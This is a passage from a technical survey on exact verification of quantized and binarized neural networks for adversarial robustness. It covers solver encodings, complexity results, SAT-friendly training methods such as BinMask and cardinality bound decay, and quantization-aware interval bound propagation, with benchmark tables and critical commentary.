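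| Radius | MNIST, older encoding | MNIST, new encoding | Fashion-MNIST, older encoding | Fashion-MNIST, new encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9 | 100.0 | 50.6 | 87.4 |
| 2 | 20.2 | 94.9 | 7.8 | 81.1 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 74.0 | 2.3 | 62.8 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 55.7 | 0.0 | 40.9 |

On the MNIST images that each encoding solved, the median time fell from 2,798 seconds to 5, and the mean from 3,931 to 90. The mean of 90 is far above the median because a minority of images were very slow, and both figures exclude images that timed out. A radius of 4 is also small, about 0.016 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, while work on full-precision networks often uses 0.1 or more for MNIST.

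Nearly all of the improvement came from using intervals to remove impossible clamp cases. With every technique switched on, the solver decided 318 of 391 MNIST images in 7.9 hours. Without the removal of impossible clamp cases, it decided only 88, in 83.2 hours. Switching off either the shorter bit-vectors or the reuse of multiplications reduced the number of decided images by at most three, and without the shorter bit-vectors the total time fell to 5.1 hours. Henzinger and colleagues suspect that these two techniques create dependencies between variables that hinder the solver's local search.

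Zhang and colleagues reported that QVIP was about a hundred times faster than this verifier on networks of 858 to 894 neurons and could handle radii of up to 30. Huang and colleagues then scaled up to networks with two hidden layers of 512 neurons each, or about 670,000 parameters. Their tool, EQV, searches for a counterexample with a short gradient attack, using the straight-through estimator to pass gradients through the rounding. It also tries to prove the property with interval-style bounds. If neither method settles the question, EQV solves the integer program, using the bounds to rule out some of its cases.

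All their networks were eight-bit MNIST classifiers. The table shows the percentage of 100 test images that EQV left undecided after 30 minutes per image.

| Network | Radius 4 | Radius 8 | Radius 12 | Radius 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer of 100 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 hidden layers of 100 | 3 | 16 | 37 | 34 |
| 3 hidden layers of 100 | 4 | 49 | 70 | 54 |
| 2 hidden layers of 256 | 8 | 51 | 72 | 49 |
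| 2 hidden layers of 512 | 11 | 82 | 92 | 78 |
| 1 convolutional layer, 4 channels | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Depth seems to matter more than width, since networks with three layers of 100 neurons were about as hard to verify as those with two layers of 256. On the largest network at radius 8, EQV left 87 images undecided after five minutes and still left 82 after thirty. Running the integer program and the bounds on 20 parallel threads improved results by less than 10%.

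The bounds again accounted for much of the speedup. For the convolutional network in the table at radius 4, the integer program alone exceeded the five-minute limit on 94 of 100 images. With bounds and the attack added, EQV finished all 100 in 205 seconds. The bounds help most at small radii and the attack at large ones. Images are hardest to verify when their largest safe radius is close to the radius being tested, because the bounds are too loose to prove robustness and counterexamples are rare or absent.

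Exact encodings also scale badly for real-valued networks, as *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) notes, so the leading tools for those networks use branch and bound. Researchers are still refining exact encodings for quantized networks. For binarized networks, *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) replaces a separate problem for each wrong class with one problem that covers every wrong class.

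### Is the quantized problem harder in principle?

Henzinger and colleagues argued that better tools alone cannot close the gap to real-valued networks. For a real-valued ReLU network and a linear property, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Henzinger and colleagues proved that a version of the quantized problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains NP, and most researchers believe it is strictly larger, though nobody has proved it.

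The theorem requires the property to be a formula in bit-vector logic, which can combine the individual bits of the outputs, for example "no bit is 1 in both outputs". It also requires the bit-width to be part of the problem, written as a binary number, so twenty-one binary digits are enough to specify neurons a million bits wide.

The proof depends on such enormous widths. It starts from statements like "for every a there is a b with a ≠ b", where a and b are true or false. Deciding statements of this kind, with any number of variables, is the standard PSPACE-complete problem. The network represents both values of a at once with the constant 01, one bit for each value. The input is a two-bit string that gives a choice of b for each value of a. The property requires a and b to differ at both positions, and the input 10 achieves this, so the statement is true. For "there is a b such that a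 ≠ b for every a", the network copies one bit of b to both positions. This allows only 00 and 11, and neither differs from 01 at both positions, so the statement is false. Every further "for every" variable doubles the width, so twenty of them need more than a million bits.

Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, examine the two conditions separately.

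| Network | Linear property | Bit-vector property |
|---|---|---|
| Already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Full-precision, to be quantized to a fixed-point width given in binary | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Full-precision, to be quantized to a floating-point format given in binary | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, within NEXPTIME |

NEXPTIME is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. If the floating-point exponent has a constant width, the bit-vector problem is PSPACE-complete as well.

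A counterexample for an already quantized network is an input at the network's own bit-width, so it is not much longer than a few of the weights. Checking it means running the network and evaluating the property, which takes polynomial time for both linear and bit-vector properties if each arithmetic operation counts as one step. For very wide fixed-point numbers, Alsmann and colleagues show that a machine can process all the numbers one bit at a time, storing little more than the carries. Floating-point addition must first align the two numbers, which may require storing exponentially many bits.

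In Alsmann and colleagues' table, a bit-vector property leaves the problem in NP when the network is already quantized, so PSPACE-hardness also requires the bit-width to be given separately in binary. This doesn't quite support their introduction, which attributes the rise from NP to PSPACE to the richer property language and not to quantization. The NP result for linear properties and a separate bit-width is less secure than the others because its proof assumes that quantizing the network takes polynomial time. That assumption seems generous, since the weight 1/3 has no finite binary expansion and its quantized value at a width of a million bits is about a million digits long.

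None of this affects the usual safety properties of a finished eight-bit network. Robustness and controller rules of the form c·z + d ≤ 0 are linear and the bit-width is fixed, so the problem is NP-complete, just as it is for real-valued networks. Alsmann and colleagues conclude that exact tools for quantized networks are feasible "without any asymptotic overhead", but this is true only of the complexity class. An NP-complete problem can involve a search through 2^n cases or 64^n cases, and the second search becomes infeasible at a much smaller n. The PSPACE result therefore cannot explain why the six-bit classifier was slow to verify. More likely reasons are the many rounding cases and less developed tools.

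### Keeping the verifier out of the inner loop

At the mean of 90 seconds per image that Henzinger and colleagues measured, verifying each of MNIST's 60,000 training images once would take about 62 days, and training normally passes over the data many times. Even at the two seconds per image that EQV took for the small convolutional network at radius 4, one pass would take 34 hours. Many images would also become hard to verify at some point during training, because an image that goes from vulnerable to robust at radius ε has to pass through a stage where its largest safe radius is close to ε.

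Besides being slow, exact verification returns a verdict of "robust" or "not robust" that gradient descent cannot use directly, because the verdict is a step function of the weights, like a rounded output. A counterexample can serve as a training input, but a gradient attack usually finds one with far less computation.

Training methods for verified quantized networks avoid this computational burden in three ways. Some make the network easier for the solver, and the most radical of these binarize it so that a SAT solver can work on it directly. Others train on interval bounds of the integer network, which are quick to compute, and leave exact verification until the end, as Lechner and colleagues do with a verifier that splits undecided cases. The remaining methods call the verifier only between rounds of training, either to collect counterexamples for the next round or to decide how many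 bits each layer needs.

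## Binarized networks trained to suit a SAT solver

A SAT solver works on variables that are either true or false, and a binarized network computes almost entirely with such values. Every activation between the input and the final scores is a single bit, so a neuron has two possible outputs, compared with 64 for a six-bit neuron. Yet earlier verifiers for binarized networks scaled even worse than those for real-valued networks, as Jia and Rinard (2020) note in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*. In 2020, two groups therefore changed the training so that the finished network contains less of what slows a solver down.

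### A neuron as a counting rule

A binarized neuron adds up its inputs with weights of 1 or −1, applies batch normalization, and outputs 1 if the result is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Batch normalization rescales and shifts the sum by amounts that stay fixed after training. Take a neuron with five inputs, a scale of 0.5 and a shift of −0.3. Its output y is 1 exactly when

0.5 · (x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − x₅) − 0.3 ≥ 0

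which is the same as x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − x₅ ≥ 0.6. Write ¬x for the opposite of x, so that −x₂ equals ¬x₂ − 1 and −x₅ equals ¬x₅ − 1. Moving the two constants to the right gives

x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + ¬x₅ ≥ 2.6

The left side is a whole number, so rounding the threshold up from 2.6 to 3 doesn't change the output. A device can store the 3 and skip the batch normalization. The output y is 1 exactly when at least three of the five literals x₁, ¬x₂, x₃, x₄ and ¬x₅ are true (a literal is a variable or its negation). Such a rule is called a reified cardinality constraint. For the inputs 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, the true literals are x₁, ¬x₂ and x₄, so y is 1.

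Most SAT solvers accept only clauses, which are lists of literals of which at least one must be true. The neuron above needs 20 of them: ten to make sure that y = 1 only if every trio of literals contains a true one, and ten to force y = 1 whenever some trio is entirely true. With 500 inputs and a threshold of 250, the same method would need more than 10^149 clauses. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, avoided this with a running count. They add a variable r(i, j) that is true when at least j of the first i literals are true, and define it by

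r(i, j) ⇔ (lᵢ and r(i − 1, j − 1)) or r(i − 1, j)

where lᵢ is the i-th literal. The output y is then r(5, 3). This takes about n·b extra variables for n literals and a threshold of b, or 15 for the example and 125,000 for the large neuron.

The robustness query has the same form as for other integer networks, and comparing two class scores also reduces to counting literals. Using the 2018 encoding on a network with five fully connected layers, a solver decided the query for 180 of 200 MNIST images at a radius of one brightness level. But the formulas had millions of variables and clauses, and the network had not been trained to make them easier to solve.

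### Fewer connections and fixed neurons

Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *In Search for a SAT-friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture*, looked for what makes these formulas hard to solve. One cause is that no weight is 0, so each neuron depends on the whole preceding layer, which makes the counts long.

The other is that a solver can rarely infer anything from a neuron whose output is undecided. In the example, suppose x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, so two of the five literals are false. If y has to be 1, the other three literals must all be true, and the solver can immediately infer x₃ = 1, x₄ = 1 and x₅ = 0. If y is undecided, the three remaining inputs can take any values, because each combination is consistent with some value of y. The solver has to guess, and may make many guesses before it reaches a contradiction.

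Against the long counts they used ternary quantization, which turns a full-precision weight w into

a = sign(w) if |w| ≥ T, and 0 otherwise

They chose the threshold T, 0.03 or 0.04 depending on the dataset, from the weights of an ordinary binarized network. Because the rule applies in every forward pass, training can make up for the lost connections. If x₂ and x₄ drop out of the example and the shift stays the same, the condition becomes x₁ + x₃ + ¬x₅ ≥ 1.6, which means at least two of the three terms must be true, and the running count needs 6 variables instead of 15. An optional L1 penalty, which adds the absolute size of the weights to the loss, pushes more of them below T.

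Against the open outputs they adapted a method that Xiao and colleagues had developed in 2019 for ReLU networks. It uses interval bound propagation to bound the value z whose sign determines a neuron's output. If both bounds on z have the same sign, the output is constant and the solver can replace the whole counting rule with it. Training rewards this with an extra loss term:

−tanh(1 + lb(z) · ub(z))

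In the example, z lies between −1.3 and 1.2 when all five inputs are free, and the term is about 0.51. If we know that x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1, z lies between 0.2 and 1.2, y is always 1, and the term falls to about −0.85. On average, this stabilized about 40% of the neurons.

Narodytska and colleagues tested combinations of these changes on networks with four hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, and a version of MNIST with pieces of photographs behind the digits. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the average number of variables in the formula for a radius of five brightness levels.

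| Training | MNIST accuracy | Fashion accuracy | Background accuracy | MNIST variables | Fashion variables | Background variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary binarized | 96.5 | 82.1 | 74.3 | – | – | – |
| Ternary | 96.4 | 84.1 | 78.2 | 63,000 | 34,000 | 24,000 |
| Ternary, stabilized | 95.9 | 83.2 | 78.3 | 42,000 | 19,000 | 12,000 |
| Ternary, L1 | 96.0 | 83.7 | 78.4 | 8,000 | 34,000 | 17,000 |
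| Ternary, L1, stabilized | 95.2 | 82.9 | 80.0 | 11,000 | 12,000 | 10,000 |

Formula sizes are missing for the ordinary networks because most attempts on them ran out of memory or time. Ternary quantization cut the non-zero parameters from 623,000 to between 32,000 and 41,000. Accuracy barely fell on MNIST and rose on the other two datasets, where the dense network may have been overfitting. With the modified networks, the SAT solver reached an answer for at least 95% of the images within 100 seconds in all but one case. Stabilization made the solver three to six times faster, although it slightly enlarged the formula on MNIST with the L1 penalty. Sparse, stable networks also helped an integer-programming solver, so the benefit isn't limited to SAT solvers.

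The paper's main speed-up, 10 to 20 times, is relative to earlier published results on smaller networks. Part of this speed-up is on a harder problem, counting how many of the permitted perturbations are harmful. An approximate counting tool produced a count within ten minutes for about 80% of the attackable images. Earlier work had needed 24 hours for a network with about 50,000 parameters and still produced no count for many images.

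Narodytska and colleagues deliberately kept this training independent of any particular property, including robustness, so that a user could later check whichever property mattered. A network that is easy for a solver to verify can therefore still be easy to fool. At a radius of five on MNIST, the solver found attacks on 13 of 100 images for the ternary network with the L1 penalty, and on 43 after stabilization.

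### A solver that counts

Jia and Rinard's system, EEV, changes both the solver and the training, and also trains for robustness. Its solver, MiniSatCS, extends the SAT solver MiniSat to handle each neuron as a single rule instead of thousands of clauses. MiniSatCS counts how many of each neuron's literals are known to be true and how many are known to be false. In the example, it sets y to 1 once three literals are true and to 0 once three are false. If y is known first, it sets the remaining literals as soon as only one choice is left.

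In the ablations, MiniSatCS's mean solving time was 1.35 to 5,105 times shorter than those of the other solvers. A referee, in the public NeurIPS reviews of *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020), objected that other solvers already handled such counting rules without translating them. The published paper includes one of these, RoundingSat. On a large MNIST network trained with all of EEV's techniques, RoundingSat took 0.088 seconds per image, MiniSat took 0.242 and MiniSatCS took 0.005. Training affected solving time far more than the choice of solver did. Without Jia and Rinard's training penalty on high thresholds, MiniSatCS averaged 2,443 seconds on a network of the same shape and hit its one-hour limit on 65% of the images.

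### BinMask

Ternary quantization has a weakness in convolutional networks. It removes most weights from the large fully connected layers but few from the convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image. Because of this reuse, each convolutional weight appears in many neurons' counting rules, so keeping one adds more to the solver's work than keeping a fully connected weight.

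BinMask separates the decision to keep a weight from the choice of its sign. Each weight W gets a second trainable number M, its mask, and the network uses

sign(W) · (sign(M) + 1) / 2

The quantized weight equals sign(W) if the mask M is zero or positive, and 0 if M is negative. For example, a weight with W = −0.4 and M = 0.2 acts as −1, and becomes 0 if M falls below zero. All masks start positive, so training begins with a dense network. Weight decay then pulls the positive masks steadily towards zero, so a small push from the loss is enough to switch off a weight that contributes little. Ternary quantization uses a single number to determine both a weight's sign and whether it is kept, and the threshold T needs tuning together with the L1 penalty.

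Jia and Rinard compared ternary quantization with BinMask on a small network that had two convolutional and two fully connected layers and was not trained for robustness. On MNIST, ternary quantization removed 16%, 40%, 84% and 36% of the weights in the four layers, and BinMask removed 91%, 90%, 83% and 92%. The totals were similar, at 81% and 84%, because the third layer holds most of the weights. The mean solving time was 756 seconds with ternary quantization and 0.002 seconds with BinMask, while accuracy was 97.59% and 97.35%. On CIFAR-10, BinMask reduced the mean solving time from 0.267 seconds to 0.003.

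### Lower thresholds

BinMask alone did not make verification fast for a larger network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers. On MNIST, without robust training, MiniSatCS averaged 2,595 seconds per image on the BinMask version and 2,522 on the ternary one. The size of the thresholds slowed the solver.

EEV writes its rules in the form "at most b literals are true". The five-input neuron fits this form with b = 2, because at least three literals are true exactly when at most two of their negations are. A low b shortens the running count for solvers that need one. It also lets MiniSatCS decide a neuron's output sooner. With 100 literals and b = 50, the output is certain to be 0 only after 51 literals are true, while with b = 3 four are enough. If the literals behave like coin flips, the output is hardest to predict when b is half the number of literals and gets easier as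 b moves away from that value.

Jia and Rinard therefore add a penalty called cardinality bound decay to the loss:

L_CBD = η · max(b − τ, 0)

Here b is the neuron's threshold before rounding, computed from its weights and batch normalization, so gradient descent can lower it. Jia and Rinard set τ to 5 after trying a few values, and η controls the strength of the penalty. The table shows its effect on large networks trained for robustness, at a radius of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The solving times are means over 40 images with a one-hour limit, and a dash means that they did not compute the certified accuracy because verification was too slow.

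| η | MNIST mean b | MNIST seconds | MNIST clean / certified (%) | CIFAR-10 mean b | CIFAR-10 seconds | CIFAR-10 clean / certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 148.3 | 2,443 | 98.88 / – | 123.8 | 206 | 53.91 / – |
| 0.00001 | 4.3 | 32.8 | 97.37 / – | 3.1 | 0.010 | 40.80 / 19.28 |
| 0.0001 | 3.2 | 0.009 | 96.97 / 69.04 | 2.7 | 0.009 | 38.75 / 18.81 |
| 0.0005 | 2.7 | 0.005 | 96.26 / 72.48 | 2.1 | 0.009 | 35.17 / 20.08 |

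The penalty lowers clean accuracy by less than three points on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 even its weakest setting lowers it by 13 points. This larger loss partly reflects a gain in robustness. PGD attacks failed on 15.32% of the test images for the unpenalized CIFAR-10 network and on 27.06% for the weakly penalized one. The strongest setting seems a poor choice for a user who cares about clean accuracy, since it loses more than five further points while adding less than one point of certified accuracy and no speedup.

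The penalty is much less effective with ternary quantization. On the large MNIST network without robust training, it lowered the average threshold to 4.3 but left the largest at 146.3, compared with 22.3 under BinMask. The ternary network still took 886 seconds on average, compared with 0.664 seconds for the BinMask network.

### Gradients for stronger attacks

PGD attacks on a binarized network rely on the straight-through estimator. Binarized networks usually train better with a version that blocks the gradient when the sign function's input r is large in magnitude. The standard rule takes the gradient g from the output side and passes back g when |r| ≤ 1 and 0 otherwise.

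Jia and Rinard found that PGD attacks based on this rule are weak. The network learns to resist them without becoming robust, and an exact verifier then exposes the difference. Their replacement, adaptive gradient cancelling, passes on

(1 − tanh²(α·r)) · g

For an input of r = 2, the standard rule passes no gradient, while the new one passes about 7% of it when α = 1 and about 30% when α = 0.6. During training, they try values of α between 0.6 and 3.0 and keep the one that makes PGD succeed most often, since a stronger attack suggests more useful gradients.

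The next table compares the rules on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with the large network. In the last row, MiniSatCS also searched for counterexamples during the final ten epochs, on images for which PGD had found none, and training used the counterexamples it found as extra inputs.

| Gradient rule | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD attack fails (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (blocked above 1) | 35.42 | 22.79 | 11.13 |
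| tanh, α = 1 | 38.79 | 24.98 | 14.70 |
| Adaptive α | 35.17 | 24.69 | 20.08 |
| Adaptive α, with solver counterexamples | 35.00 | 26.41 | 22.55 |

Certified accuracy doubles from the first row to the last, while accuracy under attack rises by less than four points. Attacks are a bad way to measure robustness here. The clearest case is a large MNIST network that Jia and Rinard trained for a radius of 0.1 and tested at 0.3. PGD failed on 86.98% of the images, but only 40.14% were provably robust. Since the solver is complete and almost never ran out of time on this network, nearly all of the gap comes from images with real counterexamples that PGD missed.

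### How the solver influences the loss

These methods build the developers' knowledge of what makes the solver slow into the loss, using quantities that are easy to compute from the weights: the number of connections, the size of b, and the bounds on z. Training can lower all of these without running the solver, and none of the methods passes a gradient from the solver to the network. The solver does produce the counterexamples in the last row of the table, but they enter training as ordinary inputs, and the gradient comes from the network's loss on them.

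A network with low values of these penalties can therefore be verified quickly, but it may still turn out not to be robust. In certified training, by contrast, a small enough loss is itself a proof of robustness. EEV has to rely on adversarial training for robustness and verify afterwards how robust the network is.

### Speed and accuracy against real-valued networks

Jia and Rinard compared their final networks with the real-valued networks of Xiao and colleagues, which have the same small and large architectures and were also trained to make exact verification easier. The times cover building and solving the formula for one image, with a 120-second limit on solving.

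| Dataset, radius, size | Binarized: clean / certified (%) | Real-valued: clean / certified (%) | Binarized: seconds | Real-valued: seconds | Real-valued: undecided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1, small | 97.44 / 89.29 | 98.68 / 94.33 | 0.016 | 5.47 | 0.05 |
| MNIST, 0.1, large | 97.46 / 91.68 | 98.95 / 95.6 | 0.112 | 157 | 0 |
| MNIST, 0.3, small | 94.31 / 66.42 | 97.33 / 80.68 | 0.015 | 7.12 | 1.02 |
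| MNIST, 0.3, large | 96.36 / 77.59 | 97.54 / 59.6 | 0.118 | 204 | 24.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, small | 46.58 / 26.13 | 61.12 / 45.93 | 0.027 | 66.1 | 1.86 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, large | 47.35 / 30.49 | 61.41 / 41.4 | 0.175 | 366 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, small | 37.75 / 18.93 | 40.45 / 20.27 | 0.033 | 60.7 | 2.47 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, large | 35.00 / 22.55 | 42.81 / 19.8 | 0.178 | 422 | 5.4 |

The binarized networks were between 338 and 2,440 times faster to verify than the real-valued ones, and MiniSatCS settled every test image. The real-valued times come from Xiao and colleagues' paper and were measured on a different machine, but hardware can't explain a factor of several hundred. Much of the real-valued time is spent building the problem, which requires bounds on the hidden neurons for every new image. A binarized network needs only one pass over its weights, and the verifier can reuse the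 result for other images. The speed-up in solving time alone ranges from 109 to 15,897 times.

Jia and Rinard call the certified accuracy "comparable" in most cases, which is generous. The binarized network has lower certified accuracy in six of the eight rows, by 1 to 20 points. It leads only for the large architecture at the larger radii, where many real-valued verifications timed out. If all the undecided images were robust, the real-valued networks would reach 83.7% on MNIST and 25.2% on CIFAR-10 and lead there too. Each binarized result also comes from a single training run.

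The largest losses are on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where binarization lowers clean accuracy by about 14 points. Some of that loss appears even without robust training. The small binarized network reached only 55.22% without it, about six points less than the robustly trained real-valued network. Adversarial training reduces accuracy even more. The large binarized network reached 67.46% with BinMask alone and 63.18% with cardinality bound decay added, but only 47.35% after robust training at 2/255. A NeurIPS referee wondered whether larger binarized networks could close the gap while remaining quick to verify. The existing results are not very encouraging, since moving from the small to the large architecture at this radius gained less than one point of clean accuracy, though it gained over four points of certified accuracy.

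Some of the robustness on MNIST comes from rounding the input. EEV rounds each pixel to a multiple of a fixed step before the first layer. For MNIST the step is 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, which leaves three brightness levels. A black pixel shifted by 0.3 still rounds to 0, so an attacker limited to shifts of that size cannot change the black background and can move any other pixel only between two neighbouring levels. The guarantee is valid because the rounding is part of the network, but it relies on images that are mostly black and white. CIFAR-10 photographs need finer shades, and their step is about 16/255, which gives 17 levels.

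### Later solvers and architectures

Later work has mostly improved the solver or replaced the architecture. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, built counting rules into the more modern solver CryptoMiniSat and made it record a shorter explanation of each contradiction. Suppose the solver has set y to 0 in the five-input neuron and then finds four of the literals true. MiniSatCS records that y = 0 and these four literals cannot occur together. Any three of them force y to be 1, so the new solver records only three, and the resulting clause rules out more of the search. The new solver solved all 125 test problems that have no counterexample, and an independent checker confirmed 124 of the proofs. CaDiCaL, a leading solver that needs the rules translated into clauses, solved 77. The networks came from an existing benchmark, and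 Yang and colleagues did not change how they were trained.

Logic gate networks are simpler to encode for a SAT solver than binarized ones. Each neuron is a gate with two inputs, such as AND or XOR, and training picks its type from the 16 possible ones by learning a weighted mixture of them. The wiring is random and fixed. Each gate needs only a handful of clauses, and counting is necessary only at the output, where each class's score is the number of its gates that output 1. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a SAT solver to check fairness over all possible inputs instead of around one given input. For any two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity, the network must predict the same class whenever its confidence for one of them exceeds a threshold. The researchers searched for the lowest threshold at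 which this holds. With three layers of 50 to 300 gates on tables of personal data, every search finished within eight hours, except on one credit dataset when the network had more than 100 gates per layer. The networks are easy to verify because of their structure, since the researchers trained them in the ordinary way, with no term for fairness or for the solver's speed.

Truth-table networks, which Benamira, Peyrin and Hooi introduced in *Truth-Table Net* (2022), use real-valued weights inside each filter but can still be translated exactly into SAT formulas. Each filter takes only a few bits as input and outputs one bit, so the solver can use a finite table of its inputs and outputs instead of its weights. A filter with eight input bits has a table of 256 rows, however complicated its arithmetic is. The workshop version of the paper reports high certified accuracy with no timeouts and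 describes the robustness results as a proof of concept.

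## Quantization-aware interval bound propagation

The penalties on binarized networks made them quick to verify but not robust. Certified training aims for both fast verification and robustness, but ordinary interval bound propagation (IBP) computes bounds for a real-valued network. Quantization-aware interval bound propagation (QA-IBP), which Lechner and colleagues published at AAAI in 2023, computes intervals for the integer network, including every rounding and clamp, and uses those intervals in training.

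Lechner et al. present quantization-aware interval bound propagation (QA-IBP) as the first method for training certifiably robust quantized networks. That seems right for networks quantized to several bits, although Jia and Rinard had already trained binarized ones. An earlier method for quantized networks, IntRS, uses randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over the network's predictions on many noisy copies of the input. Its guarantee is only statistical, and it covers perturbations bounded by their total (Euclidean) size rather than by the change to each pixel.

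### An interval layer for integers

QA-IBP replaces every layer with a pair of functions, one for the lower bounds of the layer's outputs and one for the upper bounds. Suppose a neuron has integer weights w_j, bias b, scaling factor M and an N-bit output, and each input x_j lies in a known interval with centre μ_j and radius r_j. As in ordinary IBP, the weighted sum lies between μ − r and μ + r, where

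μ = Σ w_j μ_j + b and r = Σ |w_j| r_j

QA-IBP then applies the integer network's own operations to both ends. It multiplies each end by M, rounds it down and clamps it to the output range:

lower bound = max{ 0, min{ 2^N − 1, ⌊M · (μ − r)⌋ } }
upper bound = max{ 0, min{ 2^N − 1, ⌊M · (μ + r)⌋ } }

For example, suppose a neuron has weights 3 and −2, bias 0, M = 1/4 and a two-bit output, which can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Its first input lies in [4, 6] and its second in [1, 3], so the centres are 5 and 2 and both radii are 1. This gives μ = 3·5 − 2·2 = 11 and r = 3·1 + 2·1 = 5.

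| Step | Lower end | Centre input | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Multiply by 1/4 | 1.5 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Round down | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Clamp to 0–3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The output therefore lies in [1, 3]. No tighter interval exists for this neuron if its inputs vary independently, because inputs of 4 and 3 produce 1, and inputs of 6 and 1 produce 3. As in ordinary IBP, the bounds become loose in later layers, whose inputs depend on each other.

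Rounding can make an interval narrower or wider. If the sum lies between 12 and 15, the output is always 3 and the uncertainty disappears. If it lies between 11 and 12, the output can be 2 or 3, so rounding widens the interval from a quarter of a step to a full step.

The bounds are sound because every operation after the weighted sum is monotone, meaning that a larger input never gives a smaller output. These operations are multiplying by a positive M, rounding down and clamping. Every possible sum in the example lies between 6 and 16, so every possible output lies between the outputs for 6 and 16. The same argument covers any monotone activation function, including quantized versions of the sigmoid and tanh. It would fail for the absolute value, because the ends of the interval [−2, 1] give 2 and 1, and these bounds would miss the output 0 at input 0.

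The argument also assumes that the computer evaluating the bounds makes no rounding errors. GPU code often simulates integers in 32-bit floating point, which can represent every integer exactly only up to about 16.8 million. In Lechner and colleagues' MNIST network, neurons in the widest convolutional layer have 3,456 inputs, so the largest possible sum of 8-bit products is about 113 million. Most trained weights are much smaller than the maximum, so real sums probably stay well below 16.8 million, but a strict proof would require checking this.

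### The loss and its gradient

QA-IBP trains on a hinge loss, which is zero when a condition holds and otherwise grows in proportion to the violation. With o_y for the lower bound of the right class's score and ō_i for the upper bound of another class's score, the loss for one training example is

L = Σ max(0, ō_i − o_y), summed over all i ≠ y

If the correct class's score is in [2, 4] and the only wrong class's score is in [1, 3], the loss is 3 − 2 = 1. If training raises the correct class's interval to [4, 6], the loss drops to 0, and the example is provably robust. The same bounds could work for other linear constraints on the outputs.

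A loss of zero does not prove the property if the two bounds are equal, because the scores could then tie. Ties are practically impossible in real arithmetic but possible with 8-bit integers, and the network breaks them in favour of the class with the lower index. The verifier therefore requires o_y > ō_i. Lechner and colleagues also bound the difference between two scores directly, before the last layer. In an integer network, this is safe only if the device compares the scores before rounding them. With M = 1/4, the sums 13 and 14 both round to 3, so a proven lead of 1 before rounding can become a tie.

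The hinge loss may not have been the best choice. Its gradient is zero once the bounds separate, while the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the margin widens. Gowal and colleagues found that cross-entropy gave better verified accuracy than a hinge or softplus loss (a smoothed hinge) on every dataset and model size they tried. On their small MNIST network at ε = 0.4, replacing softplus with cross-entropy reduced the verified error by 4.42 percentage points. Lechner and colleagues do not compare hinge and cross-entropy losses for integer networks.

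Gradient descent on L needs a slope for the rounding steps, so QA-IBP inserts fake quantization after every operation that rounds. Fake quantization rounds a number to the integer grid in the forward pass but keeps it in floating point. It acts as the straight-through estimator in the backward pass. QA-IBP applies it to the weights, the biases and both bounds of each neuron, so the gradients flow through two rounded computations instead of one.

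In the example neuron, the upper end of the sum combines the positive weight 3 with the largest first input, 6, and the negative weight −2 with the smallest second input, 1. Before clamping, the slope of the upper bound with respect to the first weight is therefore 6/4 = 1.5. The lower bound combines the same weight with the smallest first input, 4, giving a slope of 4/4 = 1. An ordinary forward pass at the centre gives a slope of 5/4 = 1.25.

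### A slow start from zero

Lechner and colleagues first train the network for 5,000 steps without intervals. They then switch to the interval loss and increase ε linearly from 0 to 4 brightness levels. Gowal and colleagues also increase ε gradually. Without a gradual increase, none of their real-valued MNIST networks at ε = 0.4 exceeded 11.35% accuracy, which is about what guessing achieves with ten classes.

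After the first 5,000 steps, QA-IBP uses only the interval loss, with no term for the loss on the clean input. Gowal and colleagues found that training at a somewhat larger radius than the one used for testing improves generalization, and on CIFAR-10 they made it 10% larger. QA-IBP trains at radii up to 4 levels and tests at 4, so a slightly larger training radius may improve its accuracy a little without extra computation.

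Lechner and colleagues report training on a single GPU for 5 million gradient steps with 512 images each. For MNIST, this amounts to nearly 43,000 passes over the training set. Gowal and colleagues used 60,000 steps with 100 images each, or 100 passes. Lechner and colleagues do not explain why integer networks would need over 400 times as many passes, or whether a shorter run would have done as well.

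### Proving robustness by splitting the input

After training, a separate procedure tries to prove each test image robust. It starts with one box that contains every permitted version of the image and puts it on a list. It then repeats the following steps until the list is empty:

1. Take a box from the list and compute the output intervals for it with QA-IBP.
2. If the right class's lower bound exceeds every other class's upper bound, discard the box, because it contains no counterexample.
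3. Otherwise, search the box for a counterexample with PGD, and stop if the search finds one.
4. If it finds none, cut the box in two along its widest coordinate and put both halves on the list.

An empty list means the network is robust at this image. PGD attacks the quantized network, so any counterexample is an input that the device could receive.

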